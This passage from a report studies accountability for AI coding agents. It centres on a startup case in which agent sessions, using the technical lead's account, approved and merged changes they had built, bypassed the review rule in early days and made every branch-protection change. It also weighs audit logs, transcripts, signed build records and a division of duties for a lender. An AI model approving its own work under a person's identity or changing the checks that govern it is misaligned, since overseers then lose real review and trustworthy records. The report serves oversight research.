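Between 21 July and 16 October 2026 the team merged 786 pull requests, and Manji links 657 of them to agents. From 28 September, a change could enter the main branch, which holds the current version of the product, only after an account other than the author's had approved it and an automated check had passed. Sessions bypassed this review rule for some merges in the first few days, but it stayed in force from 3 October.

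From then until 16 October, 263 changes entered the main branch, excluding routine updates from an automated account. All 263 had the required approval and a passing check. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent session had submitted from Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 carried a label showing an agent's involvement. For each of these 57, an agent had built the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one person approving another's work.

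As intended, a session reviewed an engineer's change, confirmed that the checks had passed and submitted the approval, usually through a script. Sometimes Manji had already decided and the session passed the decision on. At other times Manji left the decision to the session. Manji kept no record of who decided each approval, so a person may have decided some of the 71.

At Bashi AI, the approval record was the same whether a person made the decision and the session entered it, or the session did both. The first is fine, just as a manager can have an assistant enter a decision into a system. In the second case, the rule had not secured a second person's judgement.

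### What the session transcripts could establish

Manji discovered the sessions' role from their transcripts, which Claude Code saves on the user's computer and which contain the commands each agent issued. Manji searched about 2,240 session files for every form of command that approves or merges a pull request, then matched each command to the event that followed it on GitHub. The event had to come within ten minutes of a direct command, or within four hours if a script was waiting for checks to finish.

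Manji then checked a random sample by hand. All 15 approval matches and 14 of the 15 merge matches were correct. In the remaining case, somebody had stopped the matched command, and a later agent command had performed the merge.

From 28 September on, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and a session submitted the approval each time. Sessions also issued at least 262 of the account's 317 merges in that period. Chung and Hassan conclude that people retain nearly all authority over merging, but their method classifies accounts mainly by GitHub's label and by name, so it would have counted all 317 merges as human.

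The transcripts could not establish who decided. They contained the session's review of the code, but did not show whether Manji had also read the change. They covered only Manji's computer, so Manji could not check whether agents had submitted the approvals that came from the engineers' accounts for the other 192 merges.

A detailed review comment is weak evidence that a person read the code closely, because an agent may have drafted it. One engineer reported that agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, while the engineer checks the findings and decides what to post. An engineer once approved eight pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters.

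The state "APPROVED" also doesn't show whether an approval was conditional. Just after the study period, an engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that could otherwise be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. Similarly, an analyst might approve a loan dataset on condition that somebody confirms its definition of default, and the pipeline could run before anyone has confirmed it.

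Both engineers said that reviews had been most useful when reviewers tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. Finding the lender's mistake required this kind of test, because the meaning of "default" was not in the script. An approval record would not show whether the reviewer had looked beyond the script.

### When the transcripts disappear

Claude Code had deleted all transcripts from before 14 September. If Manji had begun a month after the study period ended, it would probably have deleted the transcripts for the 71 approvals too. GitHub would still have shown 71 approvals by the technical lead, with no sign that an agent had submitted them.

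Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives a default deletion period of 30 days, which users can change. Anthropic's *Data usage* also gives 30 days as the standard period for keeping commercial customers' data, so customers who have lost their own copy can't count on the company to have one. A refused loan applicant could easily complain after those 30 days.

Keeping transcripts longer is a security risk, because they are unencrypted text files that can contain any customer record or password the agent read. The user can also edit them, which makes them less convincing in a dispute about what that user approved.

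A company can avoid the second problem by storing a copy that the user can't change. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how large customers can automatically send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own storage. GitHub shortens any record over one megabyte, so a printout of a large dataset might be incomplete.

Manji's 27% comes from two weeks at a single startup, so it is not an estimate for other companies. Manji both directed the agents and managed the engineers who answered the survey, and no auditor had assessed the evidence. But the same thing could happen at any company where an agent can use a person's account.

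### Who performs the check, and can anyone skip it?

Bashi AI let agents use a person's account, but a company that forbids this may still not be able to prove that anyone checked a change. Farrag and Saber compared the official documentation for four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) with the terms that make users responsible for checking output. They archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents.

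The analysis divides the work into nine events, from assigning a task and approving a plan to merging and deploying the code. It examines each event on five dimensions: authority (who may act), execution (who acted, and under what identity), verification (who must check), consequence (who answers for the output under the terms) and record (what evidence remains).

The researchers found no documented record, in any of the 36 combinations of tool and event, that the user had carried out the required check. The records showed that somebody had submitted a review or merged a change, but not that anyone had verified it. Approving a plan left no durable record. The lender's analyst approved a plan in the agent's own window, so unless the lender made another record, the session transcript may be the only evidence of that approval.

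Farrag and Saber also criticise GitHub's audit log, where administrators can search events for 180 days after they occur. The log does not distinguish an approval from a review that only comments. They conclude that after seven months nobody could establish who had endorsed a change. This seems too strong, because the review stored with the pull request shows which account submitted it and whether it was an approval.

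They classify each check by whether the software will not continue until the check is done and by whether a person performs it.

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| Work cannot continue without it | A colleague's required approval | Cursor's approval of low-risk changes; required automated tests |
| Work can continue without it | A review that the documentation only recommends | Cursor's Bugbot, which looks for faults in each pull request |

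Cursor's approval product rates the risk of each change and can approve those below a limit the user sets. This is a real barrier, because riskier changes don't get its approval, but no person has to judge the changes it does approve. The product therefore has no obvious place on a single scale from no oversight to strict oversight.

GitHub's AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If a lender switched it on for training scripts, a change of dataset could meet the approval rule without a person looking at it.

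Bashi AI's software required approval from a second account, which the company had assumed meant a second person, so its rule only seems to belong in the top left of the table. Even when a person must act, they may not exercise any judgement. For example, GitHub requires by default that someone allow tests to run on its agent's changes, but that person only has to click.

Thirteen of the fifteen compulsory mechanisms that Farrag and Saber list can be turned off or may allow exceptions. An investigator therefore needs to know which settings applied at the time. GitHub showed Bashi AI only the current settings, so Manji had to reconstruct the earlier ones from transcripts and a log that agents had helped to write.

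An independent second coder agreed with 23 of the 25 decisions they were given about the two axes. Farrag and Saber were less reliable at establishing that something was missing, and later readers refuted five of their eight formal claims that the documentation did not mention a particular feature. Saber, who joined after the first coding, read the tools' pages again to test the finding that no record shows a completed check, but the two may still have missed such a record. They also studied only what companies document, not what users do.

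### Separate identities for agents

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people hold the credentials for approval. GitHub already identifies its own agent this way. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, a log entry can show that the actor was an AI agent, which session produced the event and which person initiated it. But the person who started the session may not have judged the result.

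A separate account isn't enough by itself, because on GitHub an account that can open a pull request can also review one. Manji suggests a rule that counts only approvals from a list of named people. Agents should also be unable to change that rule. At Bashi AI, sessions had issued every change to the protection settings that appeared in the transcripts. The company planned to introduce separate identities before its audit, but had not done so when Manji finished the paper.

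Farrag and Saber describe a Cursor token that lets an outside service verify that a request came from a particular agent run. The token expires after five minutes, but a data provider that checked it could record that an agent had downloaded the file.

If the agent and the analyst had separate identities, the lender could show that the agent downloaded the loan data and that the approval came from the analyst's login. This would be good evidence that the agent didn't approve its own choice, if it had no access to that login. The records wouldn't show whether the analyst examined the data or asked another agent whether the data looked suitable.

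### Recording who made the decision

Some tools record how a command got permission as well as which account was in use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's exported logs have a field that distinguishes a decision by the user from one made by a configuration setting or by a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point). The lender could use this field to find out whether the analyst or an existing rule had allowed a download. However, the field would apply to the whole command, which might only run a script that contained the dataset's name.

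A written statement of the decision can contain more information than an approval, but Manji warns that a record the agent can write is not independent evidence. The statement should come through a channel the agent can't use. Otherwise, an agent could generate "the analyst has reviewed this dataset" as easily as it submits an approval.

Farrag and Saber mention an objection to recording checks at all. Reading leaves no record of its own, and a compulsory form may prove only that somebody filled it in. This objection applies to a box labelled "I have reviewed the data", but less to a question whose answer is not in the request, such as how late a payment must be to count as a default. A correct answer would show that the analyst had the information before approving, even if an agent had looked it up, and would make it much harder for the analyst to claim ignorance later. It still wouldn't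 show that the analyst understood how the definition would affect applicants.

### Co-author labels

Agents often label the code they write. Claude Code normally adds a line naming the model as a co-author to its commits (saved changes). GitHub's agent lists itself as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. Farrag and Saber found no common standard for such labels, and users can turn off the ones Claude Code adds.

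*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that people who review AI-written changes value clear statements of who owns a change and where its code came from. A label can therefore help reviewers decide what to ask. But one of Manji's engineers said that knowing whether an agent had prepared a change made no difference to the review.

A missing label is poor evidence that a person wrote the code. Manji checked 342 unlabelled pull requests from the lead's account against the transcripts and found that sessions had opened 330 of them.

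A label on a commit would prove very little about who approved a dataset. It might show that an agent helped write the script that loads the loan data, but not whether the agent or the analyst picked the dataset. A person listed as a co-author may not have approved the data either, since GitHub's agent lists whoever gave it the task. If the analyst approved the dataset in a conversation before any code existed, there would be no commit to label.

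### Signed build records

A build record lists the steps that produced a piece of software. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create, lets others confirm which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. Farrag and Saber discuss three such systems, in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, which can establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. A draft of SLSA calls for two trusted people to agree to each change on a protected branch, according to Manji, but a company still has to make sure the two accounts belong to people.

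Signed records would be most useful to the lender if the agent had swapped the dataset after approval. A record could link the finished model to the hashes of the script and data used to train it. If the approved plan also contained the dataset's hash, anyone could compare the two dataset hashes and detect the swap. A signed record is stronger evidence than an ordinary log, which the lender could have edited. However, it still depends on the training system having recorded the right file.

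If the hashes matched, the lender would know that it had trained the model on the approved file. But the signature would be valid even though the file counted late payers as defaulters. The lender would also need to control who could use the signing key. If the agent could sign with the analyst's key, the record would name the analyst even if the analyst had never seen the plan.

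## How can a team divide responsibility before the code runs?

An approval record can't show that anyone thought about what "default" meant. Before the agent starts, the lender can make that more likely by deciding whose job it is to find out what the term means. Open-source projects, a government agency and academic researchers have proposed ways to divide such work.

### What open-source projects expect of contributors

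Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they had to decide early who is responsible for code written by an agent. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of these policies, 88 (74%) require a human in the loop. Ghostty, for example, requires contributors to be able to explain their changes without help from an AI tool.

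A larger follow-up, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), classified 281 policies. It found that 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the code, but only 43.4% explicitly make the contributor responsible for it. The rest don't mention responsibility. A project can therefore require somebody to understand the code without specifying who is responsible for it if nobody did.

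The policies that do assign responsibility also differ on who holds it. The policy for Mastodon, a social network, makes the human contributor the "sole party responsible". The policy for uv, a tool for managing Python packages, makes contributors responsible for the code they publish and the project's maintainers responsible for what they merge and release. uv's policy fits the lender's case better, because the analyst proposes a model but the lender decides to use it on applicants.

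Projects mostly enforce their policies by closing poor contributions with little or no review, or by banning the contributor. Hora and colleagues leave to future research whether this reduces bad contributions. Some maintainers no longer rely on contributors' promises. One project revised its policy to "require proof that AI-assisted PRs [pull requests] actually work."

Older research on code review provides indirect evidence. Farrag and Saber cite a study of three software projects in which components whose changes received little review participation had more defects after release. The link may not be causal, since a rushed team may both review less and make more mistakes. They also cite research at one company in which only about 15% of reviewers' comments concerned possible defects, so requiring a review doesn't ensure that the reviewer looks for the fault that matters.

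The policies are mainly about code, so the lender's analyst could satisfy even Ghostty's without having looked into the data.

### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has four pillars for organisations that use agents: limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

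Under IMDA's accountability pillar, leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the organisation's policies and report problems. IMDA also tells organisations to set out each outside supplier's obligations in a contract, and to reconsider using the agent if gaps remain.

One of its examples is an agent that drafts reports at the accounting firm PwC Singapore. The owner of each use confirms that the task is suitable for an agent, and remains accountable for that use. A risk team advises on controls, and the developers monitor changes to the model. Specialists check the drafts before anyone relies on them, so the owner is not the only one checking the result.

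To counter automation bias, IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and a high-risk action may call for a written justification. Reviewers need enough knowledge of the subject to judge the request. Organisations should also monitor how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses can both be signs of rubber-stamping.

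The companies' case studies mostly describe arrangements without measuring whether they prevent mistakes. For example, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, run commands or make network requests. It explains complex commands in plain language and can ask for approval again if a previously allowed command looks suspicious. IMDA reports no figures on how many bad commands users stop as a result. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, acknowledges that suitable safeguards are still evolving.

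### Dividing duties by layer, risk or stage

Some proposals divide duties among everyone who contributes to an AI system. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies and groups the duties found in them into four layers: the origin of the model and data, the application built on them, human oversight, and governance, which includes redress for people who are harmed. It distinguishes between model providers, those who build tools on the models, the organisations that use those tools, and the people who oversee them.

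The paper argues that other researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who should review, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. It presents its own framework as a synthesis of the literature, not as a tested design. The paper treats the EU's duties for high-risk systems as already in force, although the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

Other schemes vary the amount of oversight with the risk. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, sorts its agents into five levels of independence. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, while those at the higher levels go to the company's system architects and may need testing.

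Work can also be divided by stage. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui, 2026) describes a system that helps scientists build machine learning pipelines. The system first defines the problem, then specifies the computing equipment and the pipeline, and finally generates the code. It saves a document after each stage for use in the next. At the lender, the first document could define "default" before the agent looked for data.

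The resulting models were competitive with experts' models on several tasks but did worse at grouping texts. Ali and colleagues compared the models' performance but did not test whether users noticed mistakes in the documents. The case for dividing duties in any of these ways is therefore based more on known failures than on proof that the divisions prevent them.

### Who decides what at the lender

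*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) says that organisations using coding agents have to decide who may act, which data the agents may see and what evidence a change needs before it is accepted. The table sets out these decisions for the loan model.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who checks independently | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Agent, with alternatives | Analyst | Loan officer | A copy of the data, its version and hash, and the reasons for rejecting alternatives |
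| Licence and personal data | Agent, quoting the original terms | Compliance officer | Outside lawyer, if the terms are unclear | A dated copy of the terms and the legal basis for using the data |
| Suitability | Analyst | Head of credit risk | Loan officer, using a sample of records | Both definitions of default and the results of the sample |
| Split | Agent | Analyst | Colleague, helped by a leakage checker | The list of test rows and a count of how often the agent used them |
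| Execution rights | Analyst | Engineer who runs the systems | Colleague who tries a forbidden action | The permissions in force and the result of the attempt |
| Release | Analyst | Managing director | Someone who did not build the model | Test results, the score below which the lender refuses applicants, and any unmet conditions |

The analyst decides the source and the split but not whether the data suit the lender's purpose, because that depends more on knowing about lending than on being able to read code. A loan officer could check the labels by picking 20 borrowers at random from those marked as defaulters and reading their payment histories. If a fifth of those marked had merely paid a month late, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be 0.8^20, or about 1%. If only one in twenty had paid late, the chance of missing them all would be about 36%, so the officer would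 need a larger sample.

Some datasets contain no payment histories, so the officer can't do this check on them. The head of credit risk would then have to decide whether to use a dataset when nobody at the lender can verify its most important column.

The analyst should also question the agent's random split. The lender will use the model on future applicants, so testing it on the most recent loans would be more realistic than testing it on a random fifth. The analyst has to choose the split before seeing any scores, because otherwise they could pick the one that makes the model look better.

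To limit execution rights, the engineer might give the agent a spending cap and read-only access to the data it needs. A colleague could then use the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy record. If the deletion succeeds, the permissions are wrong, even if the settings page shows read-only access.

The lender could also record how much the agent contributed to each choice. Hora and colleagues describe instructions in the open-source project shap for Claude to record whether it wrote code independently, followed a user's direction or only gave advice. The same labels would work for the choice of a dataset, but the analyst would need to confirm them because an agent's account of its own role can be wrong.

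### A better approval screen for a dataset

Instead of the short plan that the analyst approved, a more useful screen might contain the following invented details.

| Field | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Source and version | "Past loans", version of 3 March 2026, downloaded from the publisher's page; 240,000 loans made between 2012 and 2019 |
| Licence | The download page permits commercial use, but the compiler's own page gives no terms |
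| Personal data | Incomes, postcodes and repayment histories; nothing on what the compiler told the borrowers |
| Alternatives rejected | The lender's own records, because the agent has no access; a larger public dataset, because its licence forbids commercial use |
| Changes to the data | Deleting rows with an empty column would remove 91,000 loans, nearly all to people who borrowed alone |
| Open doubts | The documentation doesn't define "default"; the data contain no refused applicants |

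The list of rejected alternatives could change the analyst's decision, since the analyst may be able to get access to the lender's own records, which the agent did not have. Seeing whom the planned deletion would remove could also change the decision.

The analyst could approve, reject or edit the proposal, but the approve button would stay inactive until somebody had dealt with each open doubt. For the definition of default, somebody would have to enter how late a payment must be to count as a default, and the source for that answer. If nobody could find out, the head of credit risk would have to write down why the lender should use the data anyway.

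Much of this information should come from the dataset's publisher. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a "datasheet" that answers standard questions about why its creators made the dataset, how they collected and labelled the data, and what it is suitable for. Hugging Face encourages publishers to write "dataset cards" for a similar purpose. These documents help only if publishers fill them in, and the Data Provenance Initiative found that most datasets on popular hosting sites did not state a licence. When an agent can't find an answer, the screen should therefore show "not found" instead of a plausible guess. Each answer the agent finds should link to the original passage.

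Nobody has tested this screen, and it could make users overconfident. In experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who could see an agent's assumptions were more confident when they missed an error. An analyst who sees two open doubts may assume there are no others. The loan officer should therefore examine the sample of records before reading the agent's list.

### What only the toolmaker can do

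The lender can write rules about datasets, but if a closed product wasn't designed to stop and report a change, only the toolmaker can add that feature. When the analyst approves a dataset, the tool could save the dataset's hash, the planned changes and the number of rows that should remain (149,000 in this example), then compare these details with the data that reaches the training code.

If a download failed and the agent found an identical copy elsewhere, the work could continue, but if the agent chose a different dataset, the tool would block training until someone approved it. Checking the row count would reveal whether the agent had read only the first 50,000 rows of the right file. The tool should report every such change in the final summary, based on its own measurements rather than the agent's account.

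IMDA recommends controls like these, which the system enforces, over instructions that an agent is only supposed to follow. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was only an instruction. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it cannot be reached. If a download failed at night, the agent would have to wait until morning, which seems reasonable when the alternative is training a credit model on data nobody has approved. An analyst could avoid the delay by approving a second dataset in advance.

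The lender could do some of this itself by training the model on a machine that has no internet access and contains only the approved file. That would prevent the agent from downloading a substitute, though not from dropping rows or inventing new ones. A large customer might also get the toolmaker to promise in the contract to report substitutions. A small lender probably couldn't negotiate that, but it could choose another tool.

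### More forms can mean more reflex approvals

One objection is that people who already click through permission prompts will click through these forms too. An employee may be able to review 10 AI decisions a day but not 10,000, and at that volume is in the loop "only on paper", according to an opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch. Adding six forms to the existing prompts would probably make the problem worse.

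The forms should therefore replace most of the prompts. An automated check and restricted permissions can handle routine commands, leaving people the decisions that need judgement. The analyst in the earlier example of an impossible quota had two hours to approve 60 changes. The same two hours would allow 20 minutes for each of the six decisions in the table. Some open-source projects also limit reviewers' workload. Kilo Code, for example, generally allows each contributor no more than three open pull requests at a time.

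Fewer approval requests are not enough by themselves, because most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Users reject plans far more often than commands, so asking them about choices they understand may help, but that difference doesn't show that they would spot a bad dataset.

The lender would need to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes. It could start by monitoring rejections, as IMDA suggests. It could test reviewers more directly by occasionally submitting a proposal with a known fault, such as a dataset with the wrong definition of default, on a system where approving it has no effect. If reviewers caught three of ten such proposals, management would know it could not rely on their approval. Staff should know in advance that such tests happen, and the lender should use the results to improve the process, not to punish individuals.

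### Small teams may have no independent reviewer

The table assigns work to several people, but a small lender may have only an analyst, a loan officer and a director. No one has to be independent of every decision, though. The loan officer can check the labels because they did not choose the dataset, and the analyst can check whether the engineer's permissions stop the agent. If the director is also the head of credit risk, the lender could pay an outsider to review the model once, before release, instead of paying for dozens of reviews.

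Software can do some of the checks. For example, a leakage checker can examine the split, but a person still has to compare the two definitions of default.

Someone who works alone may catch some slips by rereading their work a day later, but this isn't an independent check. They can limit the harm by limiting what the model does. For example, a lender with no independent reviewer could use the model to decide which applications to read first, and let a loan officer make every decision without seeing the score. If the lender wants the model to refuse applicants, it should find a reviewer first.

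### The named person may become a scapegoat

Putting a name beside each decision makes it easy to blame the person named when something goes wrong. A manager could write the analyst's name in every row and have the analyst sign the document. The analyst would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

Asking the questions that Chaturvedi and colleagues find missing from much of the literature offers some protection. Before naming someone, the lender should establish what evidence that person will see and whether they have the authority to overrule the agent. The person also needs enough time and the freedom to refuse without being punished for delaying the project. If any of these is missing, the lender should instead name the manager who can provide it.

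The records should also cover managers' decisions. If the head of credit risk objects to a dataset and the director overrules them, the file should contain the objection and the director's reasons. It should also show who set the deadline. The lender should keep an exact copy of the approval screen the approver saw, because if the tool failed to report a substitution, that copy would be the approver's best defence.

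A written division of duties can't stop an employer from treating people unfairly, and an analyst who needs the job may sign whatever the director wants. But without one, blame can easily fall on the analyst anyway, because the only name in the file belongs to the person who clicked "approve".
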